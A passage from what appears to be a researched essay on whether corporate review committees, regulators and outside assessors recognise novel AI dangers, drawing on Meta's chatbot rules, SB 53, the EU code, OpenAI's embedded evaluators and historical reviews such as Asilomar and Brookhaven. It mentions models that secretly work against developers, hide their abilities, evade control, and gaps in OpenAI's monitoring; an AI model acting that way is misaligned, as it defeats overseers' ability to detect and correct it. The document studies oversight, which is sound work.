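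These answers are probably sensible for a bank or a supermarket. Their chatbots are far more likely to leak a customer's address than to cause a catastrophe, and the company that built the underlying model is better placed to test for extreme dangers. It would be more worrying if AI developers followed the same pattern.

Boards of directors have little specialist knowledge of AI to add. Morrison reported that directors still most often oversaw AI through the audit committee, which normally checks a company's accounts, although technology committees had become more popular since 2023. The Conference Board found that the share of directors with disclosed AI expertise at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, rose only from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025, while the share with cybersecurity expertise reached 27%. Only 21% of the surveyed executives said their company planned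 to add directors with dedicated AI or technology expertise.

Some companies have not told investors that their directors oversee AI. Glass Lewis, a shareholder adviser, reviewed the S&P 100 and found that 54% of the companies disclosed some oversight by directors, usually through an existing committee (described in Society for Corporate Governance, 2026). Responsibility for a failure is also often unclear. When ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, asked its members who would be ultimately responsible for harm from AI, 28% named the board or executives and 20% did not know.

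### Which AI risks do companies tell investors about?

Public companies in the United States must describe their most significant risks in an annual filing called a 10-K. For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 of these filings from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies that mentioned an AI risk rose from 4% in the filings for 2020 to 43% in those for 2024.

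They then read the AI passages in 50 of the filings for 2024, including those of the ten largest American technology companies, and sorted the sentences by hand. On average, a filing contained 11 sentences about legal risks, eight about competition and five about risks to society, such as cyberattacks, fraud and bias. The big technology companies wrote more about everything but had similar priorities, averaging 17 sentences on legal risks and eight on risks to society. None of the 50 filings mentioned dangerous capabilities in AI models or risks from many AI systems interacting.

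Technology companies also often described harm to society as a possible result of a customer's misuse or a supplier's faulty data, but seldom as a result of their own decisions about what to build.

However, a 10-K is a poor guide to what a company's reviewers notice. The law requires companies to disclose risks to the business and its investors, and lawyers have good reason to leave out anything a plaintiff could quote against the company. A safety team could be worried about a model's hacking ability while the company discussed only copyright in its filing. The sample was also small, and the filings predate the most capable models of 2026.

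The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) gives a different order. Reputational risk was the most common concern, disclosed by 38% of S&P 500 companies, ahead of cybersecurity at 20%. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found only two sentences per filing on reputation, but they counted sentences rather than companies. Legal and reputational risks are also hard to separate, since a privacy breach, for example, is both. Six companies in the Conference Board study did raise unsettled legal questions, such as who would be liable if an autonomous AI system caused harm, so a few lawyers had begun to consider newer dangers in terms of liability.

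### Meta's rules for chatbots

A case at Meta makes it harder to blame narrow review on the wrong mix of professions. The Reuters investigation *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), published on 14 August, was based on an internal document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, and so had its chief ethicist.

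Meta's rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children and to compliment a child's attractiveness, but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* (2025), which carried the Reuters story, gave other examples. A chatbot could write an argument that Black people are less intelligent than white people, despite a general ban on hate speech. It could also write a false article claiming that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, if it noted that the claim was untrue. But it could not use words such as "I recommend" to give definitive medical, legal or financial advice.

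Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that let chatbots flirt and role-play romantically with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were mistakes that contradicted Meta's policies, and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He admitted that the company had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta had not changed the other passages Reuters asked about, and it declined to share the revised document.

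Parts of the rules look like the work of people thinking about liability. A disclaimer might help defend a false article against a defamation claim, and avoiding "I recommend" might help in a case about bad medical advice. Neither does much for somebody who believes the article or follows the advice. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that a platform letting users post troubling material is different from a platform producing it, and that the legal questions about producing it were still open. If reviewers had learned their job on users' posts, the old categories may have misled them about material the platform itself produces.

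The danger to children was already known, however. Senator Edward Markey had warned Meta in 2023 that chatbots without proper safeguards threatened minors. Lawyers and press officers would normally rank sexual conversations with children among the first things to avoid. The liability reviewers approved a harm from the category they were supposed to be good at catching, so the case is not an example of them overlooking a novel catastrophic risk.

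Some people at Meta objected as early as January 2024, according to internal messages that became public in a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico and were reported in DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that it was neither advisable nor defensible for chatbots to play under-18 romantic partners for adults. Antigone Davis, its head of global safety, agreed. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, made a good reputational argument, asking whether Meta wanted its products to be known for this and saying he expected a public backlash.

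In March 2024, a Meta employee wrote that colleagues had pushed hard for controls that would let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the AI product group had refused, saying the decision was made by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. Other messages describe Zuckerberg as wanting to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers and to stop adults from creating romantic characters under 18. The filing contains no messages by Zuckerberg, and Meta says the state chose its documents selectively. In January 2026, Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready.

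Nobody outside the company knows how the approval worked. The ethicist may have read every example and agreed, objected and lost, or signed a long document after checking a few pages. The 2024 messages are about the products in general, not the meeting that approved the rules, but they show that at least some of the right people recognised the danger and said so. Those people lacked authority, and adding another ethicist to the list of signatures would not have changed that.

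### Letting software do the review

Around the same time, Meta was planning to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments for new products, according to internal documents reported by NPR in May 2025. For years, human reviewers had checked changes to Instagram and WhatsApp for possible harms, including harm to privacy or to children. Under the new system, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision, with a list of problems to fix before launch.

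Meta told NPR that it would automate only low-risk decisions and keep human experts for new and complex questions. The documents showed that it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, criticised the change and pointed to chatbots on Meta's platform that claimed to be licensed therapists and made up licence numbers.

Software may well apply a known rule more consistently than a tired reviewer, and it could leave people more time for difficult cases. Whether reviewers notice an unfamiliar danger depends largely on how the system identifies those cases. It relies on a form filled in by the product team, which usually wants to launch and can answer only the questions it is given. If no question covers the new danger, the system may classify the product as low-risk, and no human expert will see it. Meta has not published how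 often its automated reviews miss problems that a person would have caught.

### What liability reviewers catch

There is still a strong case for having lawyers and compliance officers on these committees. Privacy breaches and discrimination are common, and a company that stopped every rogue model would still do a lot of damage if it leaked its users' medical records. A committee of catastrophe specialists might take little interest in such harms. The earlier comparison of developers, researchers and recorded incidents suggested that technical people can also badly underrate ordinary fraud.

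Lawyers also have authority that researchers often lack. When a general counsel says a release would break the law, a product manager will usually listen. Meta's privacy reviews came out of an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, which has supervised the company's handling of personal data since 2012. Without that legal pressure, Meta might have had far fewer reviews to automate.

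The more ambitious version of this argument is that the law can make a catastrophic risk a familiar liability. If a company could be fined for ignoring loss of control, its lawyers would start asking about it. They would not need to worry about it themselves or understand how a model hides its abilities, as long as they insisted that someone who did understand had checked.

Ordinary lawsuits are only a partial solution. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so beyond that point a larger disaster costs its shareholders nothing extra. Courts also act after the harm, when it may be too late. Rules that apply before a release avoid both problems, and there are now two major sets of them.

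### California's SB 53 and the European code

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. These companies must publish and follow a framework for dealing with catastrophic risk. The framework has to explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, and how it reviews the results and the safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

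SB 53 requires a company to describe the "internal governance practices" that make sure it carries out its own procedures, but the company can choose who does the reviewing and could give the whole job to lawyers. Large developers must also give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to report a serious danger, and must tell officers and directors about the reports at least every quarter. A researcher who cannot persuade the committee therefore has another way to alert the company's leaders.

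The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes into more detail. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter asks them to assign responsibility for overseeing large-scale risks, managing them, monitoring how well that works, and checking the whole arrangement. One way to satisfy the code is to have a board committee oversee the risks and make particular executives responsible for particular risks. At least one executive who does not run research or product development should then support and monitor those executives' work.

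The separation matters because it makes someone senior responsible for risk without also giving them a product to launch. The rule is more about people's stake in the product than their knowledge, and the code does not reserve a place for an alignment researcher or any other profession. Under the code, companies should also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the job.

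The two sets of rules also affect which dangers reviewers look for. SB 53 covers only a "foreseeable and material" risk, and it lists the ways the harm must occur, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control. A lawyer can easily turn that list into a form. The European code names four dangers that every company must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. But it also requires companies to search for other large-scale risks from their models, so a reviewer who finds something outside those four can cite the code as a reason to pursue it.

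A company's lawyers can satisfy much of this without recognising a new danger. They can make sure that the framework exists, the right committee has met and the company has kept its promises. California penalises companies for breaking those rules, so a company that honestly follows a poor framework may be safer from a fine than one that writes an ambitious framework and falls short. Edelman described something similar in employment law. A company could respond to the risk of a fine by promising less in its framework.

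OpenAI's return to manipulation is an early test of whether the law can widen the range of risks a company considers. The European code listed manipulation as a danger three months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. The code is the most likely reason manipulation came back in OpenAI's 2026 framework, since the company left its own criteria for tracking a risk in a separate document.

OpenAI's response to the risk is less settled. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and sets no danger levels for it. It expects to deal with manipulation mainly by monitoring models after release. Its levels for loss of control are also provisional, except those for AI that improves itself.

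## Do technical experts and outsiders recognise unfamiliar dangers better?

A law can lead a company's lawyers to ask whether somebody competent has examined a model, but the company must still decide who counts as competent. It could choose people who understand the technology or people who don't depend on the company. No study has compared how well these two groups spot unfamiliar dangers from AI. The closest evidence comes from panels that judge unfamiliar ideas and from bank boards before the 2008 financial crisis.

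### Panels that judge new ideas

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, built an experiment into a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers from inside and outside the field of the disease and assigned each 15 of the 150 proposals at random. The evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or what the other evaluators thought of them.

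People who knew a proposal's subject well scored it lower than people from more distant fields. Differences in how close evaluators were to the subject accounted for 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. If only the closest experts' scores had counted, proposals would have moved by more than 30 places in the ranking on average. The likely explanation is that most evaluators can see a proposal's potential benefits, but it takes an expert to see why it might not work. Random error would not have consistently lowered the experts' scores, and the pattern did not fit self-interest.

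The most novel proposals also got lower scores, and the effect was about as large. A little novelty raised scores, so the evaluators were not against new ideas in general. The researchers had assigned evaluators at random but could not do the same with novelty, so they could not rule out that highly novel proposals are worse on average.

Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating novelty*, studied panels whose members had to state their views in front of colleagues. Employees of an international engineering company submitted 556 applications for research money between 2006 and 2008, and eight panels of managers and senior engineers decided how much of the requested money to grant. Moderately novel projects did best. Panels were more open to novel projects if their members had different kinds of expertise or if a member worked at the same location as the applicant, and less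 open when they had a lot to read.

A varied panel is more likely to include someone who understands at least part of an unfamiliar application. A member from the applicant's own office may spend more time on the application and defend it, partly because they will have to face their colleagues afterwards. But even on a varied panel, most members have to rely on other people's judgment for most of what they review. One panel member, an electrical engineer, told the researchers that on less familiar subjects the applicant's identity mattered somewhat and other experts' comments mattered a great deal.

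In an article for Imperial College London, Criscuolo advised companies to bring in outside experts with no relationship to the applicants, as the drug company GlaxoSmithKline had done. This advice goes somewhat beyond the study, because all the panel members worked for the company being studied, and a connection to the applicant helped novel projects. An outsider may judge a strange idea more fairly but may not know its author well enough to explain it to the rest of the panel.

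### From new ideas to new dangers

Whether an expert's harsher judgement makes a review committee safer depends on whether the expert is judging an argument that a model is safe or an argument that it is dangerous. Suppose a committee accepts any argument that scores at least 6 out of 10, and a specialist scores every argument 1.1 points lower than a generalist does. The product team argues that a model is safe. The generalist gives the argument 6.5 and accepts it, but the specialist gives it 5.4 and rejects it, which delays the release. If an engineer then argues that the model is dangerous and gets the same two scores, the generalist investigates and the specialist dismisses the warning.

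This example assumes that experts judge both kinds of argument equally harshly, which nobody has tested. An alignment researcher who already worries about loss of control might judge the warning less harshly. Still, the managers who approved the Challenger launch asked for proof of danger. If a committee does the same, its experts' skill at spotting weak arguments could work against the person raising the alarm.

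The penalty for novelty is more worrying on a review committee than on a grant panel. A panel that rejects a strange proposal may lose a discovery, but no one gets hurt, so it is cautious to turn down a grant because "I can't see how that would work". Rejecting a warning for the same reason is reckless, because the release then goes ahead.

The comparison is weak in other ways. A proposal comes with an author who wants the panel to understand it, while a danger may first appear as one line in a log that nobody has written up. The two studies are therefore better evidence of how people judge a concern once somebody has raised it than of who would notice it first. They also measured what panels preferred, because nobody knew which projects were best. A varied panel might back more good new ideas and also more bad ones.

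The finding about workload is probably the one that applies best to AI review committees. Even a well-qualified reviewer with 20 launches to approve before Friday has little time for an odd result that fits no category.

### Bank boards before the 2008 crisis

In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) studied the independent directors of American banks, meaning directors who did not work for the bank. Banks with more financial experts among these directors took more risk in the years before the financial crisis. They performed slightly better than other banks before the crisis and considerably worse during it.

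The experts may have recognised the risks and considered them worth taking, since shareholders gain a lot when a risky strategy works. Minton and colleagues did not think powerful chief executives had caused the risk-taking by picking experts who would approve anything. If they are right, these directors had expertise and formal independence and still supported the risks that later hurt their banks.

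Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored each large American bank on how strong and independent its risk managers were. The score depended partly on whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its best-paid executives, and how active and experienced the board's risk committee was. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their share prices fell less on their worst days.

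A director with 30 years in banking might have known exactly how a mortgage security worked without feeling responsible for asking what would happen if house prices fell nationwide. Asking was part of a chief risk officer's job, and high pay and a senior title made that officer harder for the traders to ignore.

An AI company could make the banks' mistake by filling a committee with excellent machine-learning researchers who have spent their careers making models more capable. They would understand the test results, but nobody would have the job of assuming the worst about those results. The people who know a technology best often have a stake in it, as physicists did when they reviewed the safety of their own accelerators.

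These studies can't show that changing the directors or risk managers would have changed the outcome, because a bank's existing attitude to risk may have influenced whom it hired. A bank that wanted to take more risk may have looked for directors who understood complicated investments, and a cautious bank may have been more willing to pay for a strong risk officer. The researchers allowed for many differences between banks, but they could not assign directors at random. The danger also wasn't entirely new, since property crashes and bank failures had happened many times, even if some of the investments were recent inventions.

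### Google's council and Axon's board

One well-known failure of an outside advisory board at a technology company happened at Google. In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on difficult questions about AI, such as facial recognition, and planned for it to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, mainly because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Critics also objected to Dyan Gibbens, the head of a drone company. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it.

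The council never did any work, so its failure can't be used to judge whether outsiders recognise dangers. But it does show that a committee can collapse over its membership before seeing any evidence. Google had appointed people with different political views, and because of the argument about two of them, it also lost the advice of the others, who included a computer scientist and a philosopher of information.

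Axon's ethics board lasted much longer and had some success. In 2019 it advised the company not to put facial recognition on police body cameras, partly because the technology was not reliable enough, and Axon agreed. (Axon began testing the technology with the police in Edmonton, Canada, in December 2025, after that board had gone.)

In 2022, Axon asked the board about a small trial in which police would use a drone carrying a taser only when an officer might otherwise have fired a gun. A majority recommended against even this limited trial. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced it wanted to develop such drones for schools.

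The board members who resigned said they had pleaded with Axon to pull back before it announced the drones. They saw that the system would need constant camera surveillance, which they expected to do the most harm to people the police already watched too closely. They also thought the drones had no realistic chance of stopping mass shootings. Axon had heard most of the board's objections to a much narrower plan but announced the project anyway. It paused the project only when the members were about to make their resignations public.

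In this case the outsiders recognised the problem and said so. They probably had more influence by leaving than by voting, though a board can use that influence only once. Armed drones in schools were a new product, but their harms, surveillance and police violence, were fairly familiar, so the case is weak evidence about whether such a board would recognise an unprecedented danger.

### OpenAI's well-being council

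OpenAI announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025. Its eight members were mostly specialists in psychology, psychiatry and how people use technology. The council can advise the company, but OpenAI remains responsible for its decisions. Critics pointed out that no member specialised in preventing suicide, although the parents of a teenager who had killed himself were already suing OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT.

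On the day OpenAI announced the council, Sam Altman said that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults who had verified their age. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report from March 2026, the council unanimously opposed the plan at a January meeting. Members feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get around the age checks. One member mentioned users who had killed themselves after becoming intensely attached to ChatGPT, so the council saw the connection between attachment and suicide even without the missing specialist.

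OpenAI told the council that it intended to go ahead, but then delayed the feature. The *Financial Times* reported later in March that the company had shelved it indefinitely. Employees and investors had also objected, so it is hard to tell how much the council's advice mattered. The harms the council identified were close to its members' own work, and its record doesn't show how they would respond to, say, a model that hides its abilities.

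### The October dismissals

Outsiders usually depend on a company's employees to help them understand a new danger. OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni made it uncertain whether such contact would continue. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, while METR investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' reasoning readable enough to monitor.

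The first reports concerned confidentiality. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, Sinkewicz (2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. On 9 October, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. OpenAI did not explain what each person had done.

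In their letter, Korbak and colleagues disputed that the policies were clear. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its rules for outside investigators during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak had tried to follow the rules as they then stood. By their account, Balesni had coordinated the cross-company work with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang's case involved an executive's email, which she had been given access to for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove that access, and reported herself within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

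The three also denied leaking information to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Balesni wrote on X that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI has good reasons to control who sees its unreleased models and its plans, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule with good intentions. A rule that seems clear to the lawyer who wrote it can also seem unclear to a researcher who has to answer METR's questions that afternoon. Outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth without the policies and the findings of the investigation.

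Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also feared that the company would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR, but in November OpenAI agreed further assessments with four organisations, including METR.

### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to OpenAI. The company had worked with outside testers before, and its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gave protection against blind spots as one reason for using them. Evaluators working inside the company should be able to see evidence that is unavailable to testers who receive only a finished model.

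The four organisations have different subjects and terms. Much of the table comes from OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and from the assessors' announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from partway through its training.

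| Assessor | What it examines | Access and terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to find problems during training | Researchers inside OpenAI, working mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
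| METR | Bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within agreed limits; checkpoints, test results and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally |

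All four employ people who study how models fail, so the programme brings in technical experts who are also outsiders. Their subjects are much closer to novel catastrophic risks than those of an ordinary launch review. Access has already helped METR find several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system during a pilot exercise, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

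But the assessors do not have the access Altman promised. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

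Von Arx objected that employees tell outsiders what the outsiders are missing. An assessor who sees only the approved test results might never learn that engineers had been joking for weeks about a model's odd habit. An employee who knew about the habit might also hesitate to mention it if management knew about the conversation, especially after the October dismissals.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can ask the company to confirm in writing what they have learned informally. If it refuses, Apollo may say so publicly. Korbak thought that OpenAI was quietly retreating from Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agreed that the terms fell short of the promise but still welcomed the programme, since nobody had forced the company to let these groups in.

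OpenAI may also ask for redactions before the assessors publish, though Apollo's terms don't let OpenAI remove a finding simply for being unfavourable. Under a stricter limit in its agreement, Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though a new danger would probably appear in one of those models first.

### How independent are the assessors?

OpenAI's protocols for the programme cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI must also approve the people who will work on site and can screen them for conflicts of interest. A company with valuable secrets can reasonably check who enters the building, but the approval requirement also lets OpenAI turn away an awkward critic. There is no public evidence that it has done so.

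Transluce accepts computing power, equipment and workspace from OpenAI, but no other compensation. It plans to document its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found large gaps in that standard. AEF-1 covers whether an evaluator's staff work for the AI company at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they recently left it or hope to join it.

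During METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, for example, a team member was talking to Anthropic about a job, but the checklist still correctly recorded that nobody on the team worked there. A researcher who had recently left OpenAI for METR also contributed to a report that evaluated OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not show this. Medical and scientific publishers usually ask about past interests as well. *PNAS*, for instance, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

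Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, invested in Goodfire in April 2025, though Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not establish whether Anthropic has any control over the company. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned the idea down. It would be useful for readers of Goodfire's findings to know about the investment and OpenAI's reported interest, although neither shows that Goodfire's researchers will skew their findings.

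A strict rule against such ties would exclude many of the few people who can read a training log, because most of them learned how at an AI company. A lifetime ban on former employees, for example, would have kept Christiano off OpenAI's safety committee. American heart specialists use a milder rule when they write treatment guidelines. Someone with a tie to a relevant company, including a competitor, can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. An AI company could use the same rule to draw on an expert's knowledge without letting the expert vote where they have a conflict of interest.

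Disclosure does little to stop the hope of being invited back from influencing assessors. Transluce and OpenAI plan a larger assessment in 2027, after the six-week pilot, but have not settled its terms. An assessor who writes a harsh report could lose the second invitation without OpenAI having to give a reason. Transluce has promised to publish which access requests OpenAI refused, which would make at least some kinds of retaliation visible.

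### Weighing independence against access

Suppose an employee has a 60% chance of recognising a certain danger but, with a promotion at stake, only a 50% chance of then pressing the point. The employee does both 30% of the time. An outsider with little access has a 30% chance of recognising the danger and a 90% chance of then pressing the point, and so does both 27% of the time. If better access raises the outsider's chance of recognising the danger to 50%, that figure rises to 45%.

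These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why independence and access are worth more together. If a company's employees become afraid to talk to outsiders, the outsider's chance of recognising the danger falls back towards 30%, and the employee may also become less likely to speak up.

Access can also reduce false alarms, because an outsider can ask the engineers about a strange result before reporting it. Their explanation could be wrong or self-serving, so the outsider needs enough technical knowledge to check it.

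None of the assessors can stop a release. Transluce will give the Safety and Security Committee all its findings, including those it can't publish, and can take concerns to the committee directly. The committee's directors are part-time and have no known research staff, so this gives them evidence that management has not edited. If Transluce finds something strange in an unreleased model, the directors may be the only people outside management who read about it, and they will have to recognise why it matters.

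## How did earlier committees judge catastrophes that had never happened?

Long before AI companies had review committees, physicists and biologists had to decide whether their own work might cause an unprecedented disaster. Six of these cases left good records of who took part. In most of them, somebody had pointed out the danger before the reviewers met. The reviews therefore show how different groups judged a warning, but finding out who noticed the danger means looking at the events that led up to them.

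### The atmosphere and the atomic bomb

In July 1942, Robert Oppenheimer met a small group of physicists in Berkeley, California, to work out how an atomic bomb might behave. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), they included Edward Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski. Teller worried that the heat of a bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Each fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread until the whole atmosphere had burned.

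Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that Teller took the worry that a bomb could set the atmosphere on fire to Bethe and others, who concluded that it would not. In a 1991 interview, Bethe recalled that Teller had also given the problem to Konopinski, who found that a bomb could not do this.

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report dated August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the hot air would radiate that energy away. Where they had no measurements, they assumed the worst, for example that nitrogen nuclei would react very readily. Even so, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature, though only about 1.6 times as fast at extreme temperatures that no planned bomb could reach. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect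 the reaction to spread. They also called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

Everybody who judged this danger was helping to build the bomb, and wartime secrecy kept other people out. This seems to have worked well for the physics, because Teller knew enough to describe the danger and Bethe knew enough about fusion to see why it was not real.

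It worked less well for deciding how much risk to accept. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) describes an interview in which Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, could find no calculation that produced this figure. Bethe told him through an intermediary that Compton had probably made it up, and that it was far too high. If the interview was accurate, Compton had privately chosen a limit for everyone on Earth.

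In 1946, before the first underwater nuclear test, Percy Bridgman, an expert on high pressures, worried in a letter that a bomb might set off fusion in the sea. He admitted to knowing little nuclear physics, but thought that to an outsider the case for running even a slight risk of such a disaster looked very weak. The letter reached General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, but there is no clear sign that it changed anything.

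### Asilomar and the committee that followed

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join genes from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at another laboratory, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1974, Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until somebody had assessed the dangers.

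About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research, with stricter precautions for experiments they suspected were more dangerous. Riskier experiments, for example, were to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, issued similar rules in June 1976.

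The meeting was less orderly than its reputation suggests. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), the historian Luis Campos says that technical discussion dominated and that participants neglected who would be affected. Nobel laureates argued on both sides. By Campos's account, the scientists began to set guidelines only after lawyers raised the issues of liability and laboratory leaks. The organisers had always intended to produce recommendations, so the lawyers may only have sped up the process. Still, the lawyers' concern with liability seems to have helped lead the scientists to take precautions against a danger that had never caused any harm.

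Critics complained that scientists were making the rules for their own research. Senator Edward Kennedy said they were making public policy in private. The organisers had also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Other critics thought the scientists had been too cautious. James Watson signed Berg's letter in 1974 but soon turned against the restrictions. Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism* quotes his warning against delaying research because of "unknown and unquantifiable dangers".

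The first members of NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee were all scientists. A political scientist and an ethicist soon joined. At the end of 1978, the US health secretary, Joseph Califano, enlarged the committee to 25 members and reserved places for people who knew about subjects such as law, public attitudes, public health and the environment.

NIH relaxed the rules several times in the few years after these new public members joined, as experiments continued without the harm people had feared. In 1982, though, the committee turned down a proposal to make the rules voluntary. The clearest change was in the subjects it discussed. When doctors began to consider altering patients' genes to treat them, the ethicist LeRoy Walters led a group that wrote a list of questions for researchers, including how they would choose patients and protect their privacy. A presidential commission had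 also called for oversight of gene therapy, so the public members were not solely responsible for this change.

The questions about gene therapy were important, but they mostly concerned familiar problems of consent and fairness. There is no good evidence that the public members noticed a catastrophic danger that the scientists had missed. Their record also cannot show whether they would have noticed one, because recombinant DNA has not caused the epidemic people feared in 1974.

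### The Brookhaven collider

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to smash gold nuclei together in its new Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Walter Wagner wrote to *Scientific American* to ask whether the collider might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but mentioned another speculative possibility, a particle called a strangelet.

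Ordinary nuclei contain two types of quark, while a strangelet would also contain a third. A stable, negatively charged strangelet made in the collider might attract nearby nuclei and turn them into more strange matter until it had consumed the Earth. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes the physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, who thought it conceivable that strangelets exist but unlikely that they would be stable. They also thought that theory strongly favoured a positive charge and that the collider was exceedingly unlikely to make any strangelets.

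Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked the physicists Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek to review the danger. Busza led one of the experiments that would use the collider. Three physicists connected with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, did a similar review. Both groups said the collider was safe.

The committees relied partly on theory and partly on observations of the Moon and stars. Fast particles from space have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years without turning it into strange matter. If such collisions often made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should no longer exist. The physicists used such evidence to calculate the highest risk consistent with astronomical observations, and both groups at first suggested that these upper limits were reassuring enough by themselves.

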